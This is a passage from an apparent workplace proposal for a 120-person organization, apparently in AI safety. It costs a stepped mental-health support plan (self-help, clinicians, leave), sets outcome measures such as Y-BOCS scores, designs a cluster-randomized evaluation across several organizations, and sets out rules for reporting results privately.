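At the rate in Greenberg's survey, psychological challenges would at least moderately reduce the effectiveness of about 62 people here. Suppose 12 of them try guided self-help in their own time, each with five hours of a guide's time at $100 an hour.

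Another six go straight to step three. At a rate of 1.2%, only one or two people in 120 would have OCD in a given year, so the rest of the six probably have depression, generalized anxiety or something else, and need a clinician who treats that. Each person gets an assessment, 16 sessions and three follow-ups at $250 per appointment, or $5,000 per person. If every appointment takes two hours out of the working day, each person also misses $4,000 worth of work. Three of the six see a doctor about medication, at $500 each.

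Finally, the organization sets aside four weeks of paid leave for one person who needs urgent care and assumes that insurance or a public health service covers the treatment.

| Step | People | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managers' training and digest | 120 | $34,000 |
| 2. Guided self-help | 12 | $6,000 |
| 3. Clinician, time off and medical opinions | 6 | $55,500 |
| 4. Paid leave | 1 | $16,000 |
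| Total | | $111,500 |

This comes to about $930 per employee, or half a percent of payroll, assuming 1,900 hours a year per employee. If twice as many people used steps two and three, the total would rise to $173,000. If nobody used them, the most likely reason would be that staff don't believe the service is confidential.

The plan's total cost equals 1,115 hours of work. If only the 18 people at steps two and three benefited, each would have to gain about an hour and twenty minutes of working time a week for the plan to cover its cost. Someone who gets back two hours of sleep a night might well gain that much, though the OCD trials didn't measure that gain. Nearly a third of the money goes to step one, which has the weakest evidence, so an organization with a smaller budget should cut the digest before the therapy.

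### Measuring whether it helped

The organization should choose its main measure before it starts the plan. A sensible choice is how many minutes a day people spend on repeated reading, checking, seeking reassurance and reviewing their motives, as reported in an anonymous survey. The survey could also cover sleep, hours worked and finished projects. For people with OCD, the provider can record Y-BOCS scores before treatment, afterwards and six months later. Ideally, the interviewer wouldn't know which stage the patient had reached.

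Two further measures would show whether the plan does harm. If staff file fewer safety reports after the managers' training, they may have learned that worry is unwelcome. And if participants' estimates of AI risk fall more than those of colleagues who haven't started the plan, someone is probably giving reassurance.

A before-and-after survey would need a comparison group. The organization could randomly assign half its teams to start steps one and two in January and the other half to start in July, then compare the two groups in June. Steps three and four would be open to everyone from the first day, since nobody should wait for treatment because of a study.

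One organization of 120 is too small for this. Detecting a fairly small benefit, with an effect size of 0.3, takes about 178 people in each group. But people on the same team influence each other, so a study that randomizes teams needs more. If teams have ten members and account for 5% of the differences between people, the number becomes

178 × (1 + 9 × 0.05) ≈ 258 per group

That makes 516 people, or about 740 if only 70% answer the survey. Seven organizations of this size would have to take part. Together they would employ about three-quarters as many people as the 1,100 in the 2025 estimate of the field. They would need to use the same questionnaire and let an outside team analyse the answers.

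Reporting small numbers can also compromise privacy. If a provider reports that one person on a team of eight has OCD, colleagues may guess who it is. The provider should report only totals for the whole organization, once a year, and leave out any figure below five. Under this rule, the employer would learn that six people saw a clinician but not how many had OCD. With the patients' consent, researchers could still pool the Y-BOCS scores across organizations and compare them with results from published trials.
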